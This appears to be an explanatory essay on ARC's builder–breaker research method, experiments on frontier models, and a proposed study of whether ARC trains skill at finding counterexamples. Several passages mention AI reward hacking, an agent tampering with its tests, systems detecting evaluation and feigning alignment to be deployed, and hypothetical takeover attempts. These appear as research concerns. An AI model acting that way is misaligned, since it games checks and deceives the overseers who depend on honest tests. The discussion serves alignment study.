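Turner's main complaint was that players argue about questions they could settle by experiment. He suggested finding the concepts behind the decisions of a network trained by imitation, then watching how training with rewards connects to them. Demski agreed that a builder could answer a counterexample by running a test. But he admitted to a bias against such evidence, because he didn't see how to generalise confidently from today's systems to much more capable ones.

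Christiano has argued that researchers can almost certainly study reward hacking, in which an AI gets its reward in ways nobody intended, before it becomes dangerous. They could also measure whether their remedies work. A method that relies on understanding a network's internals is even easier to test, because researchers can try it on harmless networks, as ARC does with its estimates.

Researchers could also propose solutions and look for counterexamples in experiments on frontier models, the most capable ones available. Suppose a builder claims that a change to training stops an AI agent from tampering with its tests. The breaker designs a task in which tampering would benefit the agent and seems unlikely to be noticed, and the two run the agent on it. One clear case of tampering would refute the claim, but a thousand runs without any would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with tampering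 in up to about 0.3% of runs.

Even that limit assumes the agent behaves the same way outside the test. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that AI systems already know when people are evaluating them, and that a system that simply wanted to be widely deployed would do whatever it took to look aligned. AIcrowd, which runs ARC's estimation contest, also warns on the contest page that a sufficiently capable system is unlikely to fall for traps set by its testers.

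Christiano also doubts that experiments on frontier models will help the builder much. He thinks the last few years have made it look more likely that AI systems will keep seeking reward and get better at avoiding penalties, but he wouldn't bet that these failures will suggest a remedy. He sees no interesting conceptual difference between a model that tries to get reward by hacking into the AI model host Hugging Face and one that would try to take over the US government. Such experiments may be most useful for confirming a breaker's story.

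Practising ARC's game could plausibly help someone design experiments. A breaker trying to distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator looks for a case in which the two give different answers, and an experimenter choosing between two explanations of a model's behaviour needs the same kind of case. But Turner and Demski only discussed what to test, and neither reported comparing the experiments of people who had practised the game with those of people who hadn't.

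### What careers can show

The strongest evidence from researchers' careers is the 2026 result on wide random networks by Wu and colleagues. None of the paper's four joint first authors, Wu, Lecomte, Winer and Robinson, was among ARC's three permanent members in 2023. Two of those three members, Christiano and Hilton, are the joint senior authors. So people who joined the permanent team later, or never joined it, have done leading work on a problem that required finding and fixing exact faults.

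However, all four had already done research elsewhere, and they extended a method that ARC had already published. The paper also doesn't identify who noticed that a neuron paired with itself would spoil the estimate.

According to MATS, Robinson is now looking to lead a research effort in London on the same agenda. If it goes ahead, it will test whether ARC's work can continue elsewhere under someone who learned it in Berkeley, but not whether the skill helps with other subjects.

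Christiano moved to different work in government, but he was already an experienced researcher before he founded ARC. Matolcsi's objections to ARC's agenda show that he is good at finding counterexamples, but he may have had that skill before he arrived.

ARC's expected conversion rates have the same problem. Imagine ten visitors whose skill at finding counterexamples can be scored out of 100, with five permanent posts available:

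| What really happens | Average score on arrival | Average score at the end | Average of the five who stay | Share who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five arrive at 70 and five at 40, and nobody improves | 55 | 55 | 70 | 50% |
| All arrive at 40, and five improve to 70 | 40 | 55 | 70 | 50% |
| All arrive at 40, and all improve to 70 | 40 | 70 | 70 | 50% |

An outsider who sees only the people who stay at ARC can't tell whether it teaches the skill to everybody or to nobody. The visitors who leave are therefore important evidence, but they are less likely to appear on ARC's papers or among its mentors.

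### A comparison that could separate training from selection

Testing visitors on arrival and again after ten weeks would help, but they might have improved just as much by practising elsewhere. A fairer comparison would randomly assign applicants who had already passed ARC's tests to three groups. One group would visit ARC straight away, another would spend the same hours on the same problems without an adviser, and the third would carry on with their usual work and visit later. Everyone would take the tests before and after the ten weeks.

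| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Those who practise alone improve more than those who wait | People can learn to find good counterexamples |
| Visitors improve more than those who practise alone | ARC's arrangement teaches something that practice alone doesn't |
| Visitors also gain more on problems from unrelated fields | What they learn at ARC carries over |

The tests should include algorithms with known faults and a few sound ones, so that someone who claims to break everything doesn't get a perfect score. Judges who didn't know each person's group could mark whether each counterexample worked and how many similar proposals it ruled out.

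ARC's estimation contest already provides a score for part of this. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*, contestants receive a random network's weights and a fixed computing budget, and must predict the average output of every hidden neuron. They may use sampling, AI assistance or anything else, so a high score could reflect better tools instead of better judgement. Participants in a study would therefore need to use the same tools.

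ARC also considers more than the score. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, it offers separate prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 for the methods it thinks most improve its understanding. It is less interested in entries that depend on finely tuned constants or opaque code optimised by AI.

Researchers might learn more from records of failed attempts than from final scores. One contestant published 69 research directions they had given up on, with the measurements that led them to stop. If contestants also recorded how long they spent on each idea, a study could check whether they got quicker at dropping bad ones. The contestant who published the 69 directions also tried using AI models to create lessons for themselves, but decided it wouldn't be worthwhile.

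Judges would also need to be good breakers. In a comment on *Returning to ARC*, a reader posted an AI-written summary of a tool that supposedly solves one of ARC's open problems, which is to calculate the accuracy of AlgZoo's 432-parameter network from its weights. According to the summary, the tool and sampling both gave an accuracy of 0.953019. Independent estimates would normally need more than 100 billion samples to agree to six decimal places. A judge should ask whether the tool predicted the accuracy or merely sorted the errors in the sample into categories, because the category counts would add up to the sampled total regardless of how well the tool analyzed the network. Other readers couldn't check because the reader had kept the code private.

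The main obstacle to a study is the small number of visitors. A study needs about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation. Even at fifteen visitors a year, a generous estimate, filling one group would take over four years. Detecting an effect twice as large would require about 17 people per group, and filling one group would take a little over a year.

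Robinson's London effort might allow a rougher comparison sooner, if newcomers there worked on the same problems and had little contact with Berkeley. But they would have chosen London for their own reasons, so a difference between the groups could again come from differences in who joined each one.
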